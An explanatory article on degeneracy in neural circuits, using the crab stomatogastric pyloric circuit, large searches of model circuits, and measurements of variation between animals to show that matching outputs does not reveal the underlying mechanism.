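# Degeneracy in neural circuits: why matching outputs does not reveal the mechanism

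## The crab stomach circuit and the question it raises

The stomatogastric ganglion (STG) is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Its best-known output is the pyloric rhythm, a three-part pattern of electrical activity that repeats roughly once a second. The rhythm looks almost the same across healthy animals, but the circuits that produce it differ a good deal. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023), a study of two crab species, reports two- to sixfold variation in ion channel genes and in the electrical currents they support, even within a single type of neuron.

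Two crabs can therefore share a rhythm while their circuits have quite different settings, which biologists call degeneracy. Even a perfect recording of the rhythm may not show which settings a given crab has. This raises the question of how much anyone can learn about a mechanism, the causal process that produces an output, from the output alone. Neuroscientists face this question whenever they fit a model to recordings, as does anyone who judges a computer emulation of a brain by its behavior.

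### A small circuit that keeps working in a dish

Crabs chew food in their stomachs with a gastric mill, which has three internal teeth. Behind the mill, the pylorus filters the food before it reaches the midgut (Gutierrez and Grashow, 2009, *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection*). The stomatogastric ganglion (STG) controls both. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, the gastric mill rhythm takes about 5 to 15 seconds per cycle and the pyloric rhythm about one second. The circuits that produce these rhythms are central pattern generators, meaning they don't need rhythmic input. Marder and colleagues (2005) recommended such circuits as test cases because their outputs are easy to measure and matter to the animal.

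A crab's STG has only 26 neurons, and about a third of them form the core pyloric circuit: one anterior burster (AB), two pyloric dilators (PD), one lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and five pyloric neurons (PY). Researchers can recognise each type from animal to animal by the shape of its voltage trace and the muscle its axon runs to. They can therefore measure the LP neuron in one crab and compare it with the LP neuron in another. Such one-to-one comparisons are not possible in most brain tissue.

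The connections among these cells are also known, but recordings alone were not enough to identify them. Investigators put a fine electrode inside one neuron and looked for small dips in its voltage that coincided with impulses in another. In the early 1980s, Eve Marder and Judith Eisen recorded this way from the AB, PD and LP neurons of a spiny lobster. Marder (2015) recalled in *Understanding Brains* that nine different circuits fitted everything they had recorded. Signals could travel between the same two cells in several ways because of electrical connections and indirect routes. Marder and Eisen identified the real circuit only by using light to inactivate single neurons and pairs of neurons.

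The ganglion also survives outside the animal. In the usual method, described in the University of Hawaii's *Overview of the Stomatogastric Nervous System* (2000), researchers cut out the ganglion with its nerves and keep it alive in salt solution. They lay fine wires against the nerves to record the impulses that would normally reach the muscles, which are no longer attached. These bursts of impulses correspond well to muscle activity in more intact preparations.

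This independence is limited. The University of Hawaii overview reports that almost all bursting stops in the spiny lobster when experimenters block input from higher nerve centres. The effect seems milder in the Jonah crab, where *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* reports a slower rhythm with altered timing. Many preparations therefore keep the neighbouring ganglia attached, and the isolated nervous system then works much as it does in the living animal, according to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*.

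The higher centres mainly supply neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave without changing which neurons are connected. These centres do not supply the rhythm itself. In one lobster experiment, stimulating a single input fibre about twice a second restored the gastric rhythm, whose cycle lasts many times longer than the gap between pulses.

### One pyloric cycle, step by step

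A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside negative. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels down its axon. A burst is a rapid series of spikes followed by silence. Neurons affect one another at synapses, which can be electrical or chemical. At an electrical synapse, current flows directly from cell to cell. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a transmitter that opens channels in the receiving cell. All the chemical synapses in the pyloric circuit are inhibitory, so they hold the receiving cell back from firing (*Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*). A rhythm can still arise because some of the cells fire on their own and others fire when inhibition ends.

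The cycle begins with the AB neuron and the two PD neurons. Strong electrical synapses join the three, so they burst together, even without input from the rest of the circuit. This group, usually written AB/PD, is the pacemaker. While it fires, it keeps LP and PY silent through inhibition. AB produces the fast part of this inhibition by releasing glutamate, and the PD neurons produce the slow part by releasing acetylcholine.

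The pacemaker's burst then ends by itself and the inhibition fades. LP fires first. It shows post-inhibitory rebound, meaning that inhibition leaves it readier to fire than before. Inhibition switches on a current that pushes the cell's voltage back up, so once the inhibition lifts, the cell reaches threshold quickly and fires hard. LP in turn inhibits the pacemaker.

PY also rebounds, but later. The University of Hawaii overview illustrates why with an experiment that applied equal exciting currents to LP and PY cells. When the experimenter first lowered the cells' voltage, both took longer to start firing, and the larger the drop, the more PY's delay exceeded LP's. The probable cause is the A-current, a potassium current that briefly delays firing after inhibition. Once PY cells fire, they inhibit LP, which helps keep the two bursts apart. Then the pacemaker bursts again.

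In the stomach, the PD burst appears to open a valve into the pylorus, and the LP burst closes it. The PY burst contracts a sheet of muscle behind the valve, so a wave seems to pass along the wall.

To decide whether two rhythms match, researchers compare a few measures. The duty cycle is the fraction of the cycle that a neuron spends bursting. The phase is the point in the cycle at which a burst starts or stops, measured from the start of the PD burst. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) set their computer models a target of one cycle per second, with PD bursting for 20 per cent of the cycle and LP and PY for 25 per cent each. The target had LP starting halfway through the cycle and PY three-quarters of the way through.

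Real rhythms vary around such values. In *Burst-to-burst information resetting in sequential rhythmic neural activity*, Sanchez-Martin, Elices and colleagues (2026) recorded from 23 shore crabs and found that the gap between the end of the LP burst and the start of the next PD burst lengthened and shortened with the period of the same cycle. The length of the PD burst showed no such relation. Saying that two animals have "the same rhythm" therefore means that their bursts come in the same order and proportions, within some tolerance.

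### Channels, conductances and the membrane equation

A neuron's voltage changes because ions, which are charged atoms, cross its membrane through protein pores called ion channels. Most channels admit one kind of ion, and many have gates that open and close as the voltage changes. A conductance measures how easily current flows through one type of channel or synapse. Its maximum, reached when every gate is open, roughly reflects how many channels of that type the cell has.

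Fournier and colleagues use the standard description of such a cell, which goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on the squid axon:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I_e - \sum_i I_i - \sum_s I_s$$

Here *V* is the membrane voltage, *C* is the capacitance (how much charge it takes to shift the voltage), and $I_e$ is any current that an experimenter injects. The first sum runs over the cell's own channel types and the second over its incoming synapses. Each channel current is a product of three things, a maximal conductance, a gating term and a driving voltage:

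$$I_i = \bar g_i \; m_i^{p_i} h_i^{q_i} \; (V - E_i)$$

The maximal conductance is $\bar g_i$. The gating term is the fraction of channels open at that moment. In it, *m* describes the gates that open with activation, *h* describes the gates that shut with inactivation, and the exponents give the number of gates of each kind. The driving voltage is the difference between *V* and the reversal potential $E_i$, the voltage at which that current changes direction. A synaptic current has the same form, $I_s = \bar g_s\, s\,(V - E_s)$, except that its gating term *s* depends on the voltage of the sending cell.

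The ion channel gates respond to the membrane voltage with a lag, the gates control the currents, and the currents change the voltage. This loop produces spikes and bursts.

Two cells with different conductances can carry the same total current at one voltage and different currents at another. In the models of Fournier and colleagues, the sodium current reverses at +30 millivolts and the potassium current at −80. Suppose a cell sits at −50 millivolts with 1 microsiemens of sodium conductance open. Its sodium current is 1 × (−50 − 30) = −80 nanoamperes, where the minus sign means that the current drives the voltage up. A second cell has twice the open sodium conductance, which gives −160 nanoamperes, but it also has 2.67 microsiemens of potassium conductance open, which gives +80. Its total is also −80, so the two voltages start to rise at the same rate. If both cells are moved to −40 millivolts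 with the open conductances held constant, the first carries −70 nanoamperes and the second about −33. In real cells the channel gates would also shift, so a whole circuit that matches over an entire cycle needs a much more elaborate balance.

The free parameters in these models are the maximal conductances. Each model has three cells, because one cell stands for the whole AB/PD group and another for all the PY neurons. Each cell has nine currents, giving 27 intrinsic conductances, and seven synapses bring the total to 34. Fournier and colleagues kept the gating functions, capacitance and other constants the same in every model. A parameter set is one complete choice of values for all of a circuit's conductances and other constants, so here two parameter sets can differ only in those 34 conductances. The solution set is all parameter sets that meet a stated output criterion.

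They searched for conductances that met their target and found 100 models with similar rhythms but widely scattered conductance values. An earlier search had tested twenty million model circuits. In one of the 100 models, the calcium-dependent potassium current contributed almost nothing to the PY cell's activity, while in another with a similar rhythm its contribution was plainly visible. They chose to vary only the conductances, but the other constants may also differ between living crabs, which leaves room for more hidden variation than the models explore.

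### Degeneracy, redundancy and identifiability

In biology, degeneracy usually means that elements with different structures perform the same function or yield the same output, a definition Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally gave in 2001. These elements may behave differently under other conditions. Redundancy, by contrast, means that identical copies of a component do the same job.

*Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) describes the genetic code as the classical example of degeneracy. Cells read genes in three-letter words called codons, and several codons can specify the same amino acid. UUA and CUU both specify leucine, so a cell builds the same protein from either. But if a mutation changes the middle letter from U to A, UUA becomes a stop signal that cuts the protein short, while CUU becomes a codon for a different amino acid, histidine. Two copies of UUA would be redundant rather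 than degenerate, and the same mutation would affect both in the same way.

Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that if the many solutions to a task are interchangeable, any disturbance that defeats one defeats them all, whereas if they are degenerate, a disturbance can eliminate some and spare others. Distinguishing these cases requires a perturbation, a deliberate change to the system or its conditions. Observing the system in a single context is not enough, and neither is cataloguing more solutions. Paclet and Duprat also claim that elements which are not identical must diverge in some context, though they acknowledge that this rests on a biological inference. It is safer to say that such elements may diverge, since the definition does not guarantee it.

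Whether two circuit settings count as equivalent also depends on which output one compares. Two settings of a spinal circuit that bend an elbow by 43 and 47 degrees are equivalent if the criterion is the rough size of the movement, but may not be if it is the timing of the nerve impulses. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) formally defines degeneracy relative to a stated criterion of similarity, such as burst frequency. A neuron model is degenerate if two parameter sets that lie far apart produce activity that is equivalent by that criterion. A looser criterion therefore enlarges the solution set.

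A parameter or mechanism is identifiable when the available data determine it uniquely. Degeneracy prevents researchers from identifying parameters from the output alone, because many parameter sets can produce the same output. *Dynamic causal modelling in probabilistic programming languages* (2025) describes the same obstacle in estimating the parameters of brain models. In a simpler case, a membrane has two kinds of leak channel with the same reversal potential. Their currents add together, so voltage recordings can determine the sum of the two conductances but not their separate values. A drug that blocks one kind of channel would make the separate values identifiable.

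Fournier and colleagues summarised each pyloric rhythm with eleven numbers, which are normally too few to determine the circuit's 34 unknown conductances. A full voltage trace contains far more information, as does a recording of the circuit under several conditions. Whether a mechanism can be identified therefore depends on the data available. Marder and Eisen's recordings were consistent with nine candidate wiring diagrams, and adding the inactivation experiments narrowed these to one.

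## The search through twenty million model circuits

Marder and Eisen's experiments established which pyloric neurons connect to which, but not how strong each connection must be or how many channels of each type a cell needs. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, all then at Brandeis University, used a computer model to find out. They simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-cell pyloric circuit and compared the output of each with recordings from 99 lobsters. Of these, 452,516 versions produced a rhythm within the lobsters' range, with very different combinations of cells and synapses.

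The model cells came from several years of work on single neurons, which had already shown that neurons with the same firing pattern can have different conductances.

### Earlier work on single neurons

Modellers who lack a full set of measurements from one cell usually average the values from several animals. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) showed that the average can describe a cell unlike any of those averaged. Golowasch and colleagues took a model neuron with five adjustable conductances, drew 2,000 random parameter sets, and kept the 164 cells that fired a single spike in each burst. These cells stood in for recordings of one type of neuron in 164 animals. A cell built from the average conductances of the 164 fired three spikes per burst.

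The cause is the interaction between two of the conductances. To fire a second spike, a cell needs enough delayed-rectifier potassium current to bring its voltage back down after the first, and enough sodium current to start the second. A cell that is short of either one fires once. One single-spike cell had a sodium conductance of 400 millisiemens per square centimetre of membrane and a potassium conductance of 20, while another had 50 and 100. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the 164 single-spike cells form an L, and their average, at 283 and 38, falls outside it. Of 500 further cells drawn from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28 per cent fired single spikes.

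Averaging did work for cells with two or more spikes per burst. But a solution set can have a shape that experimenters can find only by measuring several conductances in the same cell.

A year earlier, Goldman, Golowasch and colleagues (2001), in *Global structure, robustness, and modulation of neuronal models*, had mapped how the activity of a model neuron depends on its five conductances. They labelled each set of conductances as silent, steadily firing or bursting. Changing several conductances together in some directions preserved the activity pattern, while relatively small changes in other directions switched it to another. They reproduced some of these results in real stomatogastric neurons with a dynamic clamp, a device that calculates the current an extra set of channels would carry and injects it into the cell.

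In 2003 Prinz, Billimoria and Marder replaced random draws with a regular grid. They varied eight conductances in a model neuron, setting each to one of six evenly spaced levels, starting from zero. Every combination of levels gave $6^8$ = 1,679,616 neurons, of which 1,120,235 burst, according to *1.7 million model neurons*, a guide to the resulting database.

Taylor, Hickey and colleagues (2006), in *Structure and Visualization of High-Dimensional Conductance Spaces*, selected the cells in this database that fire one spike per burst and burst every 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. This narrow group spanned the full tested range of all eight conductances. Taylor and colleagues also checked whether cells with the same type of activity form separate regions on the grid, and found 99.99 per cent of the bursting cells in a single connected region. Almost any of these cells can be changed into any other by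 adjusting one conductance by one level at a time, without passing through a cell that does not burst. A living neuron that slowly adjusts its channels could in principle make the same changes and keep bursting throughout.

Six levels per conductance is a coarse grid, and a cell between two grid points might behave like neither. The team that built the database tested this by simulating randomly chosen neurons between grid points. Taylor and colleagues report that 90 per cent had the same type of activity as the nearest grid point.

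### Building the circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated a circuit of three cells and seven synapses, the same kind that Fournier and colleagues later used. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, each through one fast and one slow synapse. LP inhibits both the pacemaker and PY, and PY inhibits LP.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder could not simulate every combination of parameters. Three cells with eight conductances each, at six levels per conductance, give about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> combinations even with the synapses fixed. They therefore tested neurons from the single-cell database in isolation and kept a small pool for each role in the circuit.

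A candidate pacemaker had to burst by itself every one to two seconds, with a duty cycle between 0.3 and 0.4, and brief inputs had to shift its bursts much as they do in the real pacemaker. Nine neurons met these requirements. The modellers kept five, chosen to be as varied as possible, with periods from 1.46 to 1.64 seconds. Degeneracy appears even among these five. Pacemakers 1 and 2 burst every 1.46 and 1.49 seconds in isolation, although pacemaker 1 has four times the sodium conductance and twice the calcium-dependent potassium conductance of pacemaker 2. Their other six conductances are equal.

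Candidates for LP and PY had to be silent or fire slowly when isolated, as the real cells do. They also had to rebound from both weak and strong inhibition with a burst of at least five spikes. After weak inhibition, the delay before the rebound had to be less than 250 milliseconds for LP and 300 to 500 milliseconds for PY. This left 31 candidates for LP and 57 for PY, from which the modellers chose five LP cells and six PY cells. The chosen cells still behaved differently from one another. For example, one PY cell fired steadily when isolated, while another was silent until a burst of inhibition triggered it to fire indefinitely.

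Each synapse could have a maximal conductance of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), and the three synapses onto PY could also have 1 nS. Each nonzero value is roughly three times the one before it, because a small change matters at a weak synapse, while doubling a strong one usually has little effect. A value of 0 removes the synapse. At 100 nS, the synapse holds the receiving cell close to the synapse's reversal potential for as long as the input lasts, so a larger value would add little.

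With five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, there are 150 possible trios of cells. The synapses can take 5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup> = 135,000 combinations of strengths. The total is

$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

The program ran each circuit for three simulated seconds to let it settle, then continued in one-second stretches until it could classify the output. The search took several months on a computer cluster.

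### Two filters

Most of the circuits produced nothing like a pyloric rhythm. In some, one or more cells stayed silent or fired continuously. In others, the bursts varied from cycle to cycle, or PY burst only every other cycle. Some circuits produced three regular bursts in the wrong order, with PY ahead of LP.

The first filter tested only whether all three cells burst periodically and in the right order. The pacemaker had to stop before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. This filter passed 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent. They included all 150 trios of cells and, for each synapse, every strength on the grid.

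Such a loose criterion might be expected to let many settings through. Prinz, Bucher and Marder therefore added a second filter based on real timing. They measured fifteen features of the pyloric rhythm in the 99 lobsters and required a circuit to fall within two standard deviations of the mean on every one. These are some of the limits:

| Feature | Lowest allowed | Lobster mean | Highest allowed |
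|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle period | 0.95 s | 1.51 s | 2.07 s |
| PD burst duration | 0.32 s | 0.58 s | 0.85 s |
| Gap from end of LP burst to start of PY burst | −0.18 s | −0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| LP duty cycle | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Phase at which LP starts | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Phase at which PY starts | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

A negative gap means that the two bursts overlap, as they do slightly in the average lobster.

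The second filter passed 452,516 circuits, which is 11 per cent of those with the right burst order and 2.2 per cent of the total. It is less strict than fifteen independent tests would be, because the period, the three burst durations and the two gaps between bursts determine the other nine features by simple arithmetic. The limits are also wide because lobsters differ from one another. For example, the longest allowed cycle is more than twice as long as the shortest.

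### What the surviving circuits had in common

All 150 combinations of three cells appeared among the 452,516 circuits that produced the rhythm, so no version of any cell was essential to it or incompatible with it.

Among the surviving circuits, the strengths of six of the seven synapses still covered the whole range from 0 to 100 nS. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of these circuits and never exceeded 30 nS. Experimenters had found a weak LP-to-PY synapse in real lobsters long before the search, which gave the same result from the timing of the bursts alone.

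Across the surviving circuits, the strength of a synapse could span its whole range and still be high far more often than low. The slow synapse from the pacemaker to PY was usually strong, whereas the pacemaker tended to inhibit LP through a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one. This arrangement lets LP escape from inhibition before PY, which produces the correct firing order. Experiments on real circuits point to the same arrangement. The synapse from PY to LP also tended to be strong, as it is in the animal. The rhythm therefore makes certain settings more likely, but it excludes hardly any value of a single synapse when the rest of the circuit can compensate.

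Some of the surviving circuits had one or more synapses at 0 nS, so the survivors did not all share the same wiring diagram. Prinz, Bucher and Marder gave a reason not to conclude from this that the real synapses are unnecessary. Earlier modelling had found that when an isolated cell fires chaotically, the circuit can produce a regular rhythm only if every cell receives input from at least one other. All the cells in their pools fired regularly in isolation. With less regular cells, some of the circuits that lacked a synapse might have failed.

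The second filter's limits were wide enough to pass both a circuit that ran at 1.5 seconds per cycle and one that ran at 2, so differences in the circuits' settings might simply reflect differences in their rhythms. To address this, Prinz, Bucher and Marder chose three reference circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms. For each, they collected every surviving circuit that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on all fifteen features. The groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits.

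These closely matched circuits remained diverse. Each group included every version of LP and PY, and most of the synapses still covered their full range. The pacemaker cells were the main exception, since the fast, medium and slow groups used different subsets of the five versions. The cycle period depends largely on how fast the pacemaker bursts alone, so a tight limit on the period restricts the choice of pacemaker. The modellers displayed two circuits with very similar bursting patterns, although every conductance shown differed at least threefold between them.

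The 10 per cent groups are the study's best evidence for degeneracy because they show that the diversity among the 452,516 circuits does not come simply from grouping rhythms that an observer could tell apart.

### The same synapses with different cells

The search also showed that changing only a circuit's cells can greatly change its output. Prinz, Bucher and Marder presented five circuits that had the same seven synaptic strengths but different model neurons. In the first, LP fired continuously and silenced the other two cells. The second burst irregularly, and in the third PY took part only in every other cycle. The fourth produced three bursts in the order pacemaker, PY, LP. The fifth had the correct pyloric order.

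The synapses in these circuits favoured the wrong order. The pacemaker's input was mainly slow to LP and mainly fast to PY, so it inhibited LP for longer, which explains the fourth circuit's rhythm. In the fifth, cells with different conductances produced the correct order despite the same synapses. Even the exact strength of every synapse was therefore not enough to predict which of the five rhythms a circuit would generate without information about its cells.

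Changing only the synapses had an equally large effect. Another five circuits shared the same three cells but differed in synaptic strength, and between them they showed the same five kinds of output. The rhythm depends on the cells and synapses together, so the same value of one conductance can be harmless in one circuit and disrupt the rhythm in another.

### What the model leaves out

Prinz, Bucher and Marder called their circuits "semi-realistic". Each model neuron is a single compartment with one voltage throughout, whereas the voltage in a real neuron varies along its branches. Where one model cell stands for several neurons, the model cannot represent differences among them. It also omits two types of neuron, the ventricular dilator and the inferior cardiac, and simplifies how synapses change over time.

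Modeling a cell in more detail does not necessarily remove the degeneracy. *How multiple conductances determine electrophysiological properties in a multicompartment model* describes about 600,000 versions of a model LP neuron with four compartments and eleven currents. About 1,300 of them closely matched the biological neuron's properties. That is a much smaller share than in the circuit search, but this study modeled a single cell and used different criteria.

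The 2.2 per cent figure from the circuit search is a share of the grid, so it depends on how the modellers built that grid. They selected cells that already behaved like their biological counterparts, which raised the success rate. Adding more synaptic strengths at either end of the range would also have changed the share, even though the biology stayed the same. The figure therefore does not estimate the chance that a random crab or lobster circuit would work.

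The small pools also leave out circuits that would have worked. None of the surviving circuits cycled faster than its own pacemaker in isolation, and the fastest pacemaker in the pool had a period of 1.46 seconds. The lobsters' periods start at 0.95 seconds, so the search found no solutions between 0.95 and 1.46 seconds. The search also didn't test circuits between grid points. The check that found 90 per cent agreement applied to single neurons with six levels per conductance, and the synaptic grid has far wider steps.

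Later methods avoid the grid. Fournier and colleagues scored each trial circuit by how far its rhythm was from the target and adjusted the conductances to improve the score. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* covers all 31 membrane and synaptic conductances of a pyloric model at once, whereas Prinz, Bucher and Marder could use only a few ready-made cells.

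These limits do not undermine the central result, which needs only a modest number of circuits that differ widely and produce the same output. It is still unclear how far the result applies to animals. Hooper (2004), in *Multiple routes to similar network output*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, treated it as something that modelling suggests about networks. The simulations show that a circuit with pyloric wiring could work at many settings, but they cannot show that living animals use this range, and researchers have disputed how much real circuits vary.

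### Adding dopamine and a channel blocker

All 452,516 circuits passed a test of their spontaneous activity. A real pyloric circuit also has to respond to neuromodulators, and a given neuromodulator often has a similar effect in different animals. Prinz, Bucher and Marder had already suggested that requiring the circuits to respond correctly to neuromodulators would reduce the number of solutions.

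Vargas and Prinz (2007), in *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, ran that test on all 452,516 circuits. They separately simulated the neuromodulator dopamine and 4-aminopyridine (4-AP), a drug that blocks the A-current, which normally delays rebound firing. They then looked for circuits whose period, burst frequencies and duty cycles changed in the same way as the biological circuit's.

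Circuits that match at rest should respond differently to a drug that blocks the A-current, because their model neurons contain different amounts of it. Four of the five pacemakers have an A-current conductance of 40 or 50 millisiemens per square centimetre, and the fifth has 10, so the drug removes much more conductance from the first four. Before the drug, other currents compensated for this difference. Those currents remain after the drug removes the A-current, so they are no longer balanced.

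For each substance, only a subset of the circuits responded as the real one does. The test therefore ruled out parameter sets that could not be ruled out by the resting rhythm alone, although Vargas and Prinz do not quantify the reduction in their abstract. The circuits that responded correctly still differed widely in some of their cellular and synaptic conductances, so a correct response to either substance does not identify a single parameter set.

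## How much real circuits differ and how neurons keep the output steady

In 2007, Nowotny, Szűcs and colleagues objected in *Models wagging the dog* that the search through twenty million model circuits is weak evidence about how animals are built. The search counts every combination of parameter values that passes its test, including some that living lobsters may never produce. Their own observations pointed to tighter control. Szűcs and Selverston had already argued in *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network* that because pyloric activity is consistent, the parameters behind it must be too.

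Nowotny and colleagues overstated the database study's conclusion when they took it to be that real circuits are built with widely varying parameters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) had written only that there "could be" considerable variability between animals. The argument from consistent activity is also incomplete, because the database contains thousands of circuits with consistent activity and inconsistent parameters. But the critics were right that no simulation could establish how much real circuits vary, and they went on to collect more data.

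Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008), in *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, isolated LP neurons from six lobsters by blocking their inputs with a drug and killing other neurons with light. LP bursts look much alike across lobsters when the circuit is intact, but the six isolated cells fired quite differently. Their average gaps between spikes ranged from 47 to 204 milliseconds, a more than fourfold difference, although the paper gives the spread as about threefold.

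The cells behaved more alike when the experimenters injected steady currents. A strong negative current produced short, regular bursts in every cell. As the current became less negative, the bursts lengthened, then became irregular, and finally gave way to continuous firing. Nowotny and colleagues fitted a model with 20 adjustable parameters to one of the cells and found that some parameters had to stay close to particular values while others were almost arbitrary. They thought that real neurons probably lie between having fixed parameters and having parameters that can vary almost freely. This position is milder than the one they took in 2007. Their recordings support it, because the cells differed in isolation but behaved alike in a circuit, as one would expect if the circuit compensates for their differences.

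### Several measurements from the same crab

Researchers have to measure two properties in the same animal to find out whether one offsets the other. Goaillard and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, did this in Jonah crabs. They first recorded about two minutes of the pyloric rhythm from each of 69 animals. The average cycle length ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds across crabs, but each crab's pace was nearly constant. The phases hardly depended on the pace, so LP started firing at about the same point in the cycle in slow and fast crabs.

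The team then concentrated on the LP neuron, because each crab has only one. The fast inhibition from AB and the slow inhibition from the PD neurons overlap in LP, so an electrode there picks up only the combined current. Goaillard and colleagues separated the two using the voltage at which each current changes direction, about −70 millivolts for the AB synapse and −90 for the PD synapse. The combined current changes direction somewhere in between, at an average of the two voltages weighted by the strength of each synapse:

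$$E_{\text{total}} = \frac{g_{AB}\,E_{AB} + g_{PD}\,E_{PD}}{g_{AB} + g_{PD}}$$

With the average measured strengths, 97 nanosiemens (nS) for the AB synapse and 57 nS for the PD synapse, the formula gives −77.4 millivolts (mV). The average measured value was −77.5 mV. In individual crabs, the measured value ranged from −85 to −73 mV, so the PD synapse dominated in some animals and the AB synapse in others.

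In some of the crabs they also measured an excitatory current that a neuromodulator, crustacean cardioactive peptide, switches on in LP. The current's size varied almost sixfold between animals. The table gives the spread of each quantity as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Quantity | Crabs | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle period | 69 | 0.90 s | 18.8% |
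| AB synapse onto LP | 22 | 97 nS | 32.5% |
| PD synapse onto LP | 22 | 57 nS | 40.5% |
| Both synapses combined | 22 | 154 nS | 18.9% |
| Peak modulator-activated current in LP | 15 | 3.19 nA | 38.6% |

The combined inhibition varied less than either of its parts, because crabs with a strong PD synapse tended to have a weak AB synapse. The standard deviation of the total was 29 nS, compared with about 39 nS if the two had varied independently. Some of this negative correlation could come from the method, because an error in the measured reversal voltage makes one synapse look too strong and the other too weak.

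Finally, the team's David Schulz counted the messenger RNA (mRNA) for six ion channel genes. mRNA is the copy of a gene from which a cell builds protein. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder had reported in 2006 that channel expression varies between crabs even within one identified type of neuron. That study and others had found two- to fourfold differences in the currents and in the mRNA.

Measurement error cannot explain most of this variation. If it did, a crab's two PD neurons would differ in mRNA levels about as much as PD neurons from different crabs, but they are much more similar. Different genes and life histories probably both contribute, since these were wild crabs that had spent years foraging in the Atlantic. Goaillard and colleagues note, however, that neurons of the same type also vary in genetically identical mice.

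These measurements answer the main part of the 2007 objection by showing that healthy crabs do have circuits with widely different settings, as the database suggested they might. Marder (2018) concluded in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution.

### Which differences affect the rhythm

Goaillard and colleagues point out that a parameter can vary between animals for two reasons. It may have little effect on the output, as when a synapse that already silences its target is made stronger. Or it may have a large effect, and another parameter has to vary with it to compensate. In the second case, the two parameters should be correlated across animals.

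Some parameters did correlate with one another and with the rhythm. LP started later in the cycle in crabs with a stronger PD synapse. The correlation coefficient was 0.77, so the strength of this synapse accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in LP's starting phase. The crabs' parameters therefore differ partly because their rhythms differ slightly, and an observer who measured phases precisely enough could guess something about the PD synapse from the rhythm alone.

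LP fired later in crabs with a large neuromodulator-activated current (r = 0.75), even though this current excites LP and should make it fire earlier. This is probably because these crabs also tended to have a strong PD synapse (r = 0.56), which delays LP. Goaillard and colleagues suggest that crabs regulate the current and the synapse together and that the extra excitation cancels part of the extra inhibition. An investigator who measured only the current and the phase would have concluded that an excitatory current delays firing.

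In LP, the delay before firing in seconds, but not the phase, correlated with the expression of the channel genes for two currents, the A-current and the current that inhibition switches on. In the PD neurons, expression of the A-current gene closely followed the cycle period, which makes sense because the A-current delays the start of a burst.

Many of these correlations come from samples of 8 to 22 crabs, and the team tested dozens of correlations, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance. Even if a correlation is real, the circuit may not need it. The modellers found no strong correlations between parameters among the roughly 1,300 model LP neurons that matched the biological cell, so cells can evidently behave like LP without them.

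*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022) partly supports the critics. It reports that the parameters with the greatest influence on phase varied least between animals, while those that varied more had little effect. If this holds generally, crabs keep fairly tight control over the parameters that determine timing and let others vary, much as the 2008 model of the LP neuron suggested. The large fold ranges would then overstate how differently the circuits work.

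### Leech hearts and artificial synapses

In leeches, a central pattern generator drives the motor neurons that make the tubular hearts contract. On one side of the body, these neurons fire in sequence from segment to segment, which sends a wave of contraction along the heart. On the other side, they fire almost together. Motor neurons in different segments receive inhibition from the same four interneurons. Investigators have measured these synapses and found that the same synapse can be several times stronger in one animal than in another.

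The leech's output also varies considerably between animals. *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* concludes that each leech has its own functional pattern in the pattern generator, the motor neurons and the hearts. On the wave side, for instance, the delay between the motor neurons of segments 8 and 12 differs substantially between individuals. This is the same complication as in the crab, where part of the variation in settings appears in the output.

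It is less clear whether the ion channels of these motor neurons also differ between leeches. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* concludes that they need not, because differences in the synapses and in the timing of the inputs could account for the differences in phase. The relative importance of synapses and ion channels may vary between circuits. The model pyloric circuits of Fournier and colleagues tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the cells' own conductances.

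Correlations across animals cannot show that a change in one conductance makes up for a difference elsewhere. To test this, an experimenter has to set the conductance, which the dynamic clamp makes possible. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes a circuit that connects two gastric mill neurons in a crab's ganglion through simulated synapses. Drugs isolate the neurons, and electrodes send their voltages to a computer. The computer calculates the current that each cell would receive if the two inhibited each other, adds a current that helps the cells recover from inhibition, and injects the result.

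Grashow and colleagues (2010) used artificial synapses of this kind to make crab neurons with different intrinsic properties burst alike. This is direct evidence that the compensation seen in models also works in living cells, which have channels and branches that the models leave out. However, the experimenters adjusted the conductances, which a crab would have to do by itself.

### Sea slugs that swim alike

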